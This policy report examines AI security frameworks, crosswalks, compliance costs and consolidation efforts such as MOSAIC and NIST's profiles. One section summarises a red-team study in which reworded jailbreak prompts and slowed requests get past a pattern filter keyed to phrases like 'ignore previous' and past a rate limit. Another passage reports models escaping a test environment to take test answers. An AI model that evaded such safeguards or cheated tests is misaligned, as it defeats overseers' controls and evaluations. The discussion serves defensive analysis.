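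*An Alignment Between the CRA's Essential Requirements and the ATT&CK's Mitigations* (2025) maps the defensive measures in MITRE's ATT&CK to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, with difficult cases settled by negotiation. It matches each measure to only one legal requirement, the "most representative and illuminating" one. Negotiation can catch mistakes, but unless the mappers record their first answers, readers can't tell how often they disagreed. The one-match rule also deliberately leaves out genuine relations.

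Another way to check a crosswalk is to compare it with someone else's. *AspisAI* (2026), a system for monitoring compliance with several standards, compared seven of its mappings with NIST's official references and found that four matched exactly. With so small a sample, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 84%. *AspisAI* argues that the other three weren't real errors because they pointed to controls in the same ISO family. But an auditor who asks for evidence of one control is unlikely to accept evidence of a neighboring one.

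*AppSec Core* (2026), a model of secure software development, used a larger sample of 138 pairs. It compared its mappings with the references in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, then repeated the comparison with those references shuffled to show how much agreement would arise by chance. This is a better design than reporting only a percentage. But one person made and reviewed all the mappings and also wrote the manual the model is based on. According to the paper, there has been no independent expert review, for lack of funding and a formal setting, and agreement between raters has not been measured.

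People disagree about controls even when they have written instructions. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), raters scored how well software projects had implemented controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They chose the same score 60% of the time and came within one level of each other 96.7% of the time, though two people picking scores at random would come within one level 62.5% of the time. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily the calculation penalized large differences. Many disagreements arose because a project's documentation described a control that nothing in the software enforced. Mappers face a related problem when a guide recommends a practice and a standard requires proof of it.

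### Can software do the mapping?

A simple method is to compare wording. Software counts the words in each passage, gives rare words more weight, and calculates how similar the weighted counts are. *SMSI* (2026), a paper on a system for modeling threats to machinery and other physical systems, reviews earlier work that used this method to suggest families of SP 800-53 controls. It concludes that text similarity can help the people who choose controls but can't replace them.

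*AppSec Core* reached a compatible result. Its hand-made mappings agreed with outside references far better than its automatic similarity links did. The same is likely true in AI security. For example, a similarity score would probably connect "prompt extraction" with "data extraction", although prompt extraction reveals a developer's instructions and data extraction reveals training data.

*SMSI* tests its choice of controls against MITRE's crosswalk between ATT&CK and SP 800-53, which it treats as correct. Software that reproduces every mistake in the crosswalk can therefore get a perfect score.

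Language models can take meaning into account, but they have rarely been tested on this task. *ReCon* (2026) tested eight models on a similar task, judging whether an organization's policies conformed to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002. The best, Granite 4.1 with eight billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Four of the eight scored below 60%.

These were small models suited to limited hardware, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do. Auditing also differs from mapping, because an auditor compares evidence with one control, while a mapper compares two abstract statements. No comparable test of a leading model on AI security crosswalks appears to exist. A good test would use rows on which several experts had independently agreed, but few such rows are available.

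### Does a mapped control stop the attack?

Even if every expert agrees on a mapping, the control it points to may not work. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested this directly for five of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list for language models.

The experiment used four simple programs that imitated chatbots. The first had no defenses. The second had a refusal filter, which blocked requests that matched any of eight text patterns, such as "ignore previous". The third had budget controls, which capped length, permitted only listed models and allowed at most five requests per second. The fourth had both the filter and the budget controls, required a login for its tools and removed credentials and personal data from its text. Maiorano attacked each program with the same 17 probes and counted the vulnerable responses.

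| Risk | No defenses | Refusal filter | Budget controls | All defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| System prompt leakage | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With the budget controls on, no probes succeeded for four of the five risks, but Maiorano explains that three of those results are side effects of the request limit. The probes came in quick succession from one address, so the limit cut off many of them before they could succeed. An attacker who waited a second between requests would have got through. A crosswalk based on these results would wrongly recommend limiting request rates to prevent password leaks.

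The refusal filter did well only on the first test's probes. Maiorano next collected 60 attack prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, reword each one five times. The filter had apparently eliminated prompt injection in the first test, but it now blocked only 4 of 20 injection attempts in their original wording and 5 of 100 reworded ones. For system prompt leakage, it blocked 2 of 8 originals and none of the 40 reworded versions.

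The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples are small and the five versions of each prompt aren't independent. When requests were slow enough to stay under the speed limit, budget controls blocked none of the prompts, original or reworded. This result doesn't support Maiorano's conclusion that these controls resist rewording, because there was no protection for rewording to weaken.

Maiorano also tested the full set of defenses in front of Gemini and measured the same block rates as for the filter alone. Maiorano takes this as a sign that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable. But the test counted a refusal only if the answer contained the filter's stock phrase or an error code, so it probably missed refusals in Gemini's own words.

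The prompt injection probes were all jailbreaks typed by a user, so they did not test indirect injections such as EchoLeak, which OWASP also classes as prompt injection. The experiment also left out supply chain risks, poisoning, improper output handling, weaknesses in vector databases and misinformation, because the imitation chatbots had no training data, document search or connected software to attack.

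There appears to be no similar test of the controls in SAFE-AI or of most controls in OWASP's crosswalk. Technical controls such as input checks are fairly easy to test with and without an attack. An impact assessment is much harder to test, because someone would have to compare several years of incidents at organizations that carried one out with those at similar organizations that didn't.

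## What does the number of documents cost organizations?

Using several AI security documents takes more work than using one, but nobody appears to have measured how much more. Consultations show what organizations complain about, but most figures come from vendors or concern other kinds of cybersecurity rules.

### Six costs and who bears them

The table shows how six costs probably fall on three hypothetical organizations, judging by how such organizations work. The first is a dental practice with 15 employees that buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The second is a multinational bank that runs hundreds of AI systems in 30 countries. The third is an AI developer that sells its model to thousands of businesses.

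| Cost | Dental practice | Multinational bank | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading documents | An office manager's spare time, or nobody's | Specialists in several departments | Security and policy staff, who also comment on drafts |
| Choosing among them | Hard without expertise, so it may rely on the chatbot's seller | Departments and countries may choose differently | Customers largely choose for it |
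| Reconciling terms | Small, because it rarely uses two documents | Large, because it combines reports from many suppliers | Large, because it reports one test under several headings |
| Proving the same control repeatedly | Small, unless an insurer asks | Large, because regulators and business customers ask | Largest, because any business customer can ask |
| Redoing work for new editions | Small, because it may not notice them | Changes to policies, contracts and questionnaires | Changes to test reports and customer documents |
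| Delay or inaction | Possibly its largest cost | Slower approval of new systems | Slower sales |

A developer needs to set up access restrictions for its model's weights only once, but one customer may want proof under an ISO heading, another under an SP 800-53 control, and a third in answers to its own questionnaire. A crosswalk can help the developer find the right heading, but each customer still decides whether to accept the evidence.

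Crichton and colleagues built their merged framework because making sense of the existing guidance takes time, money and expertise that many organizations lack. If the practice's office manager gives up after an hour, the practice has spent almost nothing. The main burden is the risk of a leak, which falls on its patients and doesn't appear in any budget.

### What organizations told NIST

In January 2026, NIST's AI center asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. More than 930 organizations and individuals responded, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a paper from the US think tank Technology Policy Institute, reviewed over 80 substantive filings. The most common position, held by Amazon, Microsoft and CSET among others, was that NIST should extend its existing documents and not build a parallel framework.

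This suggests that many organizations expect another framework to take time or money. It doesn't show how much, because the review doesn't estimate the hours or money that commenters spend on the documents they already have. The commenters also had other reasons to prefer extensions. A company that has already organized its work around NIST's documents gains an advantage if NIST builds on them. Few small businesses, such as dental practices, write to NIST, so the filings mostly reflect the views of technology companies, trade associations and researchers.

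Smaller organizations had some representation. ICBA, which represents community banks, asked that guidance on agents reflect the realities of community banking. ACT, an association of app makers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that ACT was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. However, ACT's complaint is about what guidance demands, which could be just as much with a single document.

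The comments submitted to NIST suggest that security concerns and a lack of practical guidance, rather than the number of documents, delay the adoption of agents. An organization can have too many documents and still lack the instructions it needs. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's official summary (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), reports wide agreement that security concerns are a barrier to adoption. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, among other things. One response, *Agent Security RFI*, argues that the field lacks mature frameworks, so adoption either stalls or proceeds unchecked until a serious breach.

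NIST received a second large set of comments on its draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April meeting. Participants in the work consistently felt the profile should build on what already exists. The comments and NIST's response also show two ways an additional document creates work.

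NIST's draft profile gave each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3. A hospital might already use another profile with different priorities, and it would have to reconcile the two before using both. Other hospitals might reconcile them differently and lose the common view of risk that profiles are meant to provide. NIST prefers to remove the priorities, which would avoid the conflict but also remove guidance on what to do first. Small organizations probably need that guidance most.

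The other concerns the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft used where AI made no difference to an outcome. Some organizations already use that phrase for their own practices, and commenters feared that readers would take it as an additional or even conflicting set of expectations. NIST proposed to state instead that it had identified no considerations specific to AI.

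Commenters also wanted to spend less time extracting information from the profile. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a meeting in May lists requests for machine-readable files, filters, version numbers and compatibility with NIST's mapping tools. NIST proposed publishing a spreadsheet with the PDF. Other commenters asked NIST to separate the duties of developers, deployers and users. That would let the dental practice skip everything meant for developers, but NIST worries that assigning roles to every outcome would make the profile more complicated.

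NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general controls to uses such as generative AI and multi-agent systems. The largest group of commenters on agents requested something similar. NIST collects feedback on the overlays through Slack and email, according to its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Outsiders can't count this feedback as easily as filings in a public docket, so it adds little to the evidence on cost.

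### What surveys measure

Surveys of security leaders mostly ask about things other than the number of guidance documents. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), a survey of 113 chief information security officers by the research and advisory firm IANS, reports that many of their teams are laying the foundations of AI governance while technical controls and visibility lag behind. A company with only one document to follow could have the same problems, so these findings don't show the effect of having many.

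Zeltser argues in *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions* that security leaders have almost no data on how their peers make AI security decisions. He writes that existing surveys cover AI adoption, incidents and governance policies, but not which assets organizations protect or who decides. He and Sounil Yu have started a survey that also covers where organizations get their controls. The results could show how many organizations use several documents.

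An industry survey in BetaNews' *AI threats surge as security teams shrink* comes closer to the subject. Its numbers are best treated as vendor figures:

- 52% of organizations maintain compliance with more than one framework. Larger companies average 3.2 frameworks and smaller ones 1.6.
- Nearly 70% rely on security questionnaires and requests for proposals to show customers how secure they are.
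- 47% say that lacking a certification has delayed sales, and 38% have lost revenue or bids for that reason.

The count seems to include all security frameworks, not just those for AI. Larger companies maintain twice as many frameworks, but they usually have far more than twice as many staff, so the burden per employee is probably heavier at small companies. The lost sales are weaker evidence that the number of frameworks is a problem, because companies without a certificate would still lose bids if only one existed.

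Vendors also make this argument without giving figures. In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, the chief executive of Lasso Security writes that teams within one company may follow different standards, "leading to chaos and inefficiency". This is plausible for the multinational bank, but the column gives no example of a company where it happened.

### The comparison with duplicated cybersecurity rules

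There is better evidence on cybersecurity regulations, which US companies have complained about for years. In 2023, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked how to harmonize them. Its *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024) covers 86 responses. The respondents, many of them membership organizations, together represented over 15,000 businesses, states and other organizations. Many respondents said that spending on compliance took resources away from security.

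A council of financial companies and associations reported that many security chiefs in the sector spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. ONCD's summary doesn't say how many security chiefs the council asked or how it measured their time, and the council had an interest in lighter regulation. The main limitation is that the figure covers all compliance work, including work that a single rule would require. The share caused by duplication must be smaller, but it can't be calculated from this figure.

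The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted the rules themselves. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in July, identifies 117 regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty of them require companies to send the government at least one of three kinds of report:

| What companies must report | Regulations |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incidents | 48 |
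| Security plans or other technical information | 52 |
| Reviews, audits or assessments | 25 |

GAO calls these requirements "potentially duplicative" because it compared the types of report, not the work a particular company does. For example, it counts up to seven rules that require transportation companies to provide security plans, but the rules cover different kinds of transport, including ships, aircraft, railroads and pipelines, so an airline wouldn't face all seven. GAO also acknowledges that sorting the regulations took judgment and that someone else might not get exactly the same results.

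An earlier GAO report in the series, *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026), summarizes a discussion of the effects on companies among seven industry representatives, each from a different sector. Most called cost a significant factor, especially for small organizations. Several said that frameworks with similar controls differ in small ways that cause confusion. One participant's sector must report incidents to its regulator within an hour, and a pending rule would require a second report within 72 hours. These accounts are firsthand, but the panel is too small to show how common the problems are.

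Voluntary AI guidance should cost companies less than these rules for three reasons. A company can ignore a voluntary document or pick one of several, whereas a bank must comply with every regulator that oversees it. No agency fines a company for departing from OWASP's list. And guides seldom set reporting deadlines. Applying the 30% to 50% figure to AI guidance would therefore be a mistake.

The difference narrows once others require a document. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a NIST standard on agents as a benchmark for reasonable care, and federal buyers and insurers to adopt it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement standards and supervisors' expectations. These requirements would affect the AI developer first, because each customer can choose a different document.

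A crosswalk can reduce only some of these costs, because it can show that two requirements match but can't make anyone accept someone else's audit. ONCD distinguishes harmonization, in which regulators use a common set of requirements, from reciprocity, in which one regulator accepts another's finding that a company has met them. If two customers both require a second login step for staff who can change a model, harmonization means that they accept the same kinds of second step, and reciprocity means that the second customer accepts the first one's check.

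Banks have gone further than most industries in sharing this work. The Cyber Risk Institute's profile condenses more than 2,500 regulatory expectations into one set, and nearly 50 financial institutions use it, according to American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks*. Its use by so many institutions suggests that it saves them work, but doesn't show how much.

GAO's newest assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, reports a discussion among experts from government, industry and universities about the obstacles to using AI for cyber defense. They mentioned outdated frameworks, and several named fragmented regulatory approaches as a key challenge. GAO lists harmonizing cybersecurity requirements among 16 options for policymakers. But the experts were discussing AI as a security tool, which is a different subject from protecting AI systems, so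 the assessment adds only a little evidence on AI security guidance. Outdated frameworks and fragmented regulation also call for different remedies, since updating a framework more often makes its users redo more work.

### An illustration: one agent, three documents

A calculation can show how the costs fit together. Every number here is invented. A team at the bank assesses one agent, which issues refunds to customers, against three documents. It makes these assumptions:

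| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Recommendations in each document | 40 |
| Reading a document and deciding what applies | 8 hours |
| Working out what one recommendation means for this agent | 15 minutes |
| Collecting evidence and testing the control | 1 hour |
| Recording the result in the document's terms | 15 minutes |
| Recommendations in the second and third documents that earlier evidence fully answers | Half, or 40 of 80 |
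| Learning to use the crosswalk | 4 hours |

All 120 recommendations apply to the agent, and someone else has already made and checked the crosswalk. Each recommendation takes 1.5 hours to assess, so three separate assessments take 3 × 8 + 120 × 1.5 = 204 hours.

With the crosswalk, the team reuses its evidence for the 40 repeated recommendations, though it still has to read each one and record the result. It saves 40 hours of testing and spends 4 learning the crosswalk. This reduces the total by 36 hours, or 18%, to 168 hours.

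The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Separately | With crosswalk | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 hours | 168 hours | 36 hours (18%) |
| Earlier evidence answers 10% of later recommendations | 204 | 200 | 4 (2%) |
| Earlier evidence answers 80% | 204 | 144 | 60 (29%) |
| Evidence takes 30 minutes | 144 | 128 | 16 (11%) |
| Evidence takes 90 minutes | 264 | 208 | 56 (21%) |
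| Reading takes 16 hours per document | 228 | 192 | 36 (16%) |
| Learning the crosswalk takes 12 hours | 204 | 176 | 28 (14%) |
| Team notices half the repeats without help | 184 | 168 | 16 (9%) |

Over these ranges, the share of recommendations that earlier evidence fully covers has the largest effect. This share is easy to overestimate, because many matches in a crosswalk may be only partial. The last row also matters, because a crosswalk is more useful when three departments work separately than when one team does all three assessments and remembers much of what it has already tested.

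In the example, only 68 of the 204 hours come from having three documents instead of one. The three documents contain 80 different recommendations. If one document contained all 80 and took 16 hours to read, the assessment would take 16 + 80 × 1.5 = 136 hours. The bank would spend those 136 hours on securing its agent however many documents there were. The crosswalk saves 36 of the 68 extra hours.

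### Is the burden overstated?

There is a reasonable case that the burden is small. Most of the documents are voluntary, so nobody has to read them all. They overlap heavily, so an organization that follows one has already done much of what the others recommend. They also serve different staff. A developer can use OWASP's list and a security analyst can use ATLAS without either needing the other's document. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition argued in comments on NIST's plan for the Cyber AI Profile that advances in AI don't necessarily require fundamental changes to how organizations handle security. If so, a company with a good security program has fairly little to add.

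This case is strongest for organizations that can choose which guidance to follow. The dental practice could follow one short guide and ignore the rest, provided someone told it which one. The case is weaker for the AI developer, whose customers can require it to follow guidance that is officially voluntary. Overlap reduces the number of new controls a company needs, but increases the number of times it has to prove that it has the same control in place. The point about different staff may not apply at a small company, where one person may be the developer, the analyst and the buyer.

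Existing evidence can't show how much the number of documents burdens organizations, because it rarely separates that burden from the burden of securing AI. Security chiefs' compliance hours and delays in adopting agents reflect both. The complaints to ONCD and GAO are specifically about duplication, but they concern binding rules and don't include the hours spent on it. The comments to NIST show a clear preference for building on existing documents but don't estimate the cost of the alternative.

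A fairly small study could do better by having several teams assess the same agent, some against one document and others against three, and record their time separately for reading, testing and writing up results. An AI developer could also count how often customers asked it last year to prove a control it had already proved to someone else. Neither method would capture the dental practice's problem, because an organization that never opens a document spends no time on it.

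## Should AI security guidance be consolidated?

Consolidation means replacing several documents with one, or making one authoritative over the rest, while coordination keeps the documents separate but aligns their terms and content. Most people who complain about the number of AI security documents recommend coordination, and hardly anyone has proposed withdrawing a document that others use. The arguments for consolidation still matter because coordination is worthwhile only if it brings some of the same benefits.

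### The growth in coalitions

Much of the newest guidance comes from coalitions, and these have multiplied. Zenity (2026), the security company that worked with MITRE on ATLAS, mapped 18 AI security initiatives and found that at least six such efforts started between April and August 2026. Seven of the 18 work on the security of agents:

- CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI
- OWASP
- MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks
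- the Cloud Security Alliance
- NIST's Agent Standards Initiative
- the Open Secure AI Alliance
- TC260, a Chinese standards committee

Zenity saw no coordination between most of these groups. All except TC260 are separately working out how an agent should prove its identity and what it may do. If they settle on different methods, a company could buy agents from two suppliers and find that neither agent accepts the other's credentials.

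The figure of 18 overstates the number of competing guides. It includes Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use an Anthropic model to find software flaws, as well as groups that share threat information or test models. Zenity puts only six of the 18 under standards and best practices. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to the subject, but anyone can check its list.

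Nvidia announced one of the newest, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on July 27, 2026. Six days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and took test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 members at launch, but other reports range from about two dozen to as many as 52, Zenity's upper figure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were absent. A week later the Alliance had more than 120 members, still without those three, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

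Its first proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The Open Secure AI Alliance would analyze the reports, warn anyone affected and look for recurring control failures. The Alliance says on its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, that SAFE will develop shared controls from those failures. SAFE would therefore produce another set of recommendations, though one based on incidents.

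It would also give organizations another place to send reports. Zenity points out that two efforts already use the name AI-ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), a nonprofit that is operating and a project ordered by the US government that has not started.

A new coalition formed to reduce fragmentation adds to it unless another group stops publishing on the same subject. CoSAI (2024), for example, complained in its founding charter of a "patchwork of guidelines and standards" that were often inconsistent. Two years later, it is one of the seven groups writing about agents.

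### The case for consolidation

Conflicting advice is the most common complaint. In the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the institute, which trains security staff, says that students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. A single document would give them one answer. *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of security controls, also describes recommendations that often conflict, which can slow implementation and increase risk.

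The SANS Institute also reports that 60% of organizations say their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and that 27% report breaches directly linked to those gaps. But these figures concern skills, and consolidating the guidance wouldn't help a team that doesn't know how to restrict an agent's permissions.

The best reply to Lee is that documents can differ without contradicting each other. A company can use ATLAS and OWASP's list together even though they define prompt injection differently. Two guides contradict each other only if they require opposite actions, and nobody appears to have counted how often that happens in AI security. Merging guides also tends to replace several precise sentences with one general one, which makes the guidance less precise.

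The case for consolidation is stronger for incident reporting. Suppose an insurer collects incident reports from 200 companies. If some count jailbreaks as prompt injections and others don't, the insurer can't add up their counts or tell which attack costs its customers most. SAFE would have the same problem looking for recurring failures across more than 120 members.

Arguably, this requires shared terms but not a shared document, since each publisher could keep its own text and cite a common set of identifiers. Progress toward shared terms has been discouraging so far. NIST wants its taxonomy to establish a common language, an aim it repeated when it released the November 2026 draft, but MITRE and OWASP still use their own names for attacks that the taxonomy has covered for years. Publishers have little reason to give up a familiar term when the benefit goes mostly to people who read several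 documents.

Buyers, by contrast, would like to name one document in a contract, and auditors would like one list to check. Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security officer of Exabeam, told Muncaster that the industry needs agreed rules on liability for agents that exceed their scope. Such rules would be hard to write without some agreement on what a careful company does. Zenity found that only two or three of the 18 initiatives work on certification and compliance, so most claims about AI safety remain voluntary and come from the companies themselves.

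But a common target doesn't have to be the only document. ISO/IEC 27001 became a usual target for information security audits while SP 800-53 and the Center for Internet Security's controls stayed in wide use. A single target also tends to become the most that suppliers do. If every supplier tests only for the attacks on one list, nobody will test for an attack missing from it, and attackers can read the list to see what it leaves out.

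### The case for keeping several documents

The documents serve different purposes. An analyst tracing an attack needs the steps in ATLAS, while a developer with only an afternoon needs a short ranking. A document that met both needs would be long, and the developer would probably not finish it.

This argument works well for ATLAS and OWASP's lists but less well for documents that serve the same purpose. CoSAI published a paper on the security of the Model Context Protocol in January 2026, and OWASP published its own guide for developers of MCP servers a month later. The guides may have different strengths, but it is hard to argue that developers needed two so close together. A difference in purpose also doesn't justify a difference in vocabulary, just as a hospital's doctors and accountants use the same department names even though they do different work.

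A better reason to keep multiple sources of guidance is that some publish faster than others. CoSAI produced at least six papers and frameworks between September 2025 and May 2026, including two on agents, while ISO/IEC 27090 took from 2022 to October 2026. An organization that relied only on the standard would have had no guidance for those four years, while agents went from experiments to products.

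Formal standards aren't always that slow, though. The UK's code of practice went from public draft to European standard in about 20 months. Frequently updated lists also make more work for readers, since each new release can break mappings to the old one. A possible compromise is a stable standard that refers readers to a frequently updated list for the attacks. The agencies' joint guides already do this with ATLAS and OWASP.

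Several documents can also make up for one another's omissions. The comparison by Kiribuchi and colleagues provides a little evidence for this. Of their 16 attacks, NIST's 2025 taxonomy lacked two and ATLAS lacked five, but only adversarial fine-tuning was missing from both.

If the two publishers' omissions were unrelated, the expected number of attacks missing from both would be 16 × (2/16) × (5/16), or about 0.6. The actual number is one, which is close, but the numbers are too small to show whether the omissions are independent. If both publishers drew on the same papers and experts, they would tend to miss the same attacks, and the second document would add much less.

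The publishers share many of the same people. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), the preliminary draft of NIST's new profile for AI, has nine authors, seven of whom work for MITRE. CoSAI has brought OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance into its coalition. Such links help keep documents consistent, but they weaken the argument that many publishers mean many independent judgments. Readers also have to open both documents to use one to correct the other, which the busiest readers won't do.

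The last argument against consolidation is that a single text would give more power to anyone who influenced it. Companies that sell AI security help write the existing documents. In a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the chief executive of the security company NeuralTrust expresses pride in being "sponsors and contributors" to the list for agents, which "closely aligns with our mission". This involvement is not improper, since people who build defenses know the attacks. But if the only list had such sponsors, readers would have no other list to compare it with.

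John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many new initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments legislate. That gives their largest members a motive to prefer requirements they already meet.

But having many forums may suit large companies even better. Zenity found that Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives, and Anthropic in eight. A start-up with 20 employees can comment on one public draft but can't send someone to ten coalitions. Zenity adds that others take part too, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has grown without Google or Anthropic. Still, a single process with published drafts and voting rules could be harder to dominate than a dozen informal ones.

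Governments can also change a text for reasons unrelated to security. Three weeks after President Trump's order on "Super Intelligence", NIST renamed its project on AI controls. NIST left the documents it had already issued unchanged, according to the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The new name does little harm by itself, but if a NIST publication were the world's only guide, one president's order would have changed the vocabulary of every bank and hospital that followed it, and a later order could change the substance of the guidance.

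An international standard is less exposed to this, because delegations from many countries vote on it. Even so, consolidation would probably leave at least one document for China and another for everyone else. China's TC260 relies on Chinese companies and research institutes to draft its standards, and Zenity found no meaningful channel between it and the other governments' efforts.

### The precedent of CVE and CWE

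Computer security has solved a similar problem. In the 1990s, each security product had its own names for software flaws. Different companies' tools had different names for the same flaw in a web program called phf, so a customer with two scanners could easily count it twice. MITRE launched the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list in 1999 to give each publicly known flaw one identifier, and the phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. More than 400 organizations, including most large software makers, can now assign CVE identifiers.

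CVE succeeded partly because companies could keep their own databases, severity ratings and advice, and only had to add a CVE number. These numbers also carry no ranking, so unlike OWASP's codes, they keep their meaning when priorities change.

The comparison between CVE and AI security guidance fails in three ways. A CVE number refers to a specific flaw in a specific product, and people can usually tell whether two reports describe the same flaw by looking at the code or the fix. No similar test settles whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Many AI attacks also don't stem from a single flaw. EchoLeak has a CVE number because Microsoft could fix Copilot, but the general tendency of language models to obey text they read isn't specific to one product. Finally, CVE identifies problems but doesn't recommend controls, so it is a precedent for sharing identifiers but not for merging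 advice.

A closer parallel is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE started in 2006 to classify the mistakes that lead to flaws. It has more than 900 entries, some for AI. CWE-1427 covers failing to separate untrusted input from a language model's instructions, and CWE-1426 covers failing to check a model's output. Both apply to EchoLeak and describe the developer's mistakes, which ATLAS leaves out.

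Guidance remained varied after CWE was introduced. In its 2021 ranking of web application risks, OWASP listed the CWE entries under each heading. Developers still get a short ranking, and their tools can report precise weaknesses. OWASP could do the same in its AI lists. The main difficulty is that CWE classifies mistakes in design and code, so it doesn't naturally cover an attacker's goals or the order of steps in an attack.

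Shared identifiers also carry the risk of depending on a single body. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, but security teams around the world had learned that a basic part of their work depended on it. A single AI security document would need an owner with more secure funding than CVE had.

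### MOSAIC: coordination without merging

MOSAIC, short for Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination, is the most direct attempt to coordinate the publishers. It began on April 21, 2026, at an invitation-only forum near Washington that the OWASP AI Exchange organized with the SANS Institute. MOSAIC names eight founding initiatives:

- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning
- the Center for Internet Security
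- the Cloud Security Alliance
- CoSAI
- NIST
- the OWASP AI Exchange
- the OWASP GenAI Security Project
- the SANS Institute

The members stay fully independent and keep their own documents. They agreed to share their plans, work toward common definitions of terms such as "safety", "security" and "risk", and communicate through GitHub. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* adds a standard "initiative card" on which each group describes its work. It also names agent identity as the first subject to coordinate, with NIST as convenor.

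That choice bears on Zenity's complaint that no shared working group connects the six Western efforts on agents. Four of them (CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST) belong to MOSAIC, and agent identity is the subject on which Zenity fears incompatible standards. Zenity's claim that nobody has the job of comparing their work is therefore too strong, at least on paper. The other two, MLCommons and the Open Secure AI Alliance, aren't among MOSAIC's founders. MOSAIC picked NIST as its convenor, but Zenity doubts that a government body is right for that role because NIST's process is slow.

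MITRE is also missing from the list of founders, so the publisher of ATLAS has no formal part in agreeing the common terms. ISO, IEC, ETSI and NCSC aren't founders either. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* mentions alignment with SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, but a different subcommittee wrote ISO/IEC 27090.

MOSAIC has delivered little that a security team could use. Its first milestone was a charter, due on August 1, 2026, that would commit the member organizations and not just the people who attended the forum. No finished charter or set of definitions appears to be public. OWASP's *MOSAIC* repository had no releases in June.

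The most useful product so far is the shared taxonomy that the AI Exchange introduced when MOSAIC formed. A test version is available on OpenCRE, an open-source platform that links passages in different standards to common requirements. Because the taxonomy serves as a hub document, someone still has to check the matches it produces.

MOSAIC's founders had mixed expectations. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, an email to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) described the worst case as a standardized map of initiatives with a few issues to align on and only a few participants. The best case was a thriving platform that helped many organizations speak with "one voice". Seven months after the forum, MOSAIC looks closer to the worst case, which van der Veer said would still be worth having.

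The same email asks the board to move quickly, before another member sets up a rival repository, and calls this OWASP's "window of opportunity". A rival repository would duplicate a project meant to reduce duplication. The members also describe the project's purpose differently. Van der Veer said in the SANS Institute's announcement that the job was not to build another framework, while the Center for Internet Security promised that MOSAIC would publish best practices, which would give organizations another set to read.

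### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST is trying to add AI guidance to frameworks that organizations already use. The Cyber AI Profile explains how AI affects each outcome in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. A hospital that already organizes its security work by those outcomes could add the AI advice under the same headings.

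Megas and colleagues released the preliminary draft on December 16, 2025. NIST planned to follow it in 2026 with an initial public draft that maps more resources to the framework. In May, NIST was still discussing changes in response to comments.

The control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, go into more detail. NIST has proposed five for AI:

- using and adapting generative AI, such as a language model assistant
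- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- running a single agent
- running several agents together
- developing AI systems

This would mean that a federal agency would not have to learn a new catalog. The maker of a virus scanner could use the predictive overlay and ignore the two overlays for agents.

Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. It released an outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. The project page, last updated on October 20, 2026, after the fiscal year had ended, still listed only the concept paper and the outline. Organizations with AI agents may wait longest because NIST started with predictive AI.

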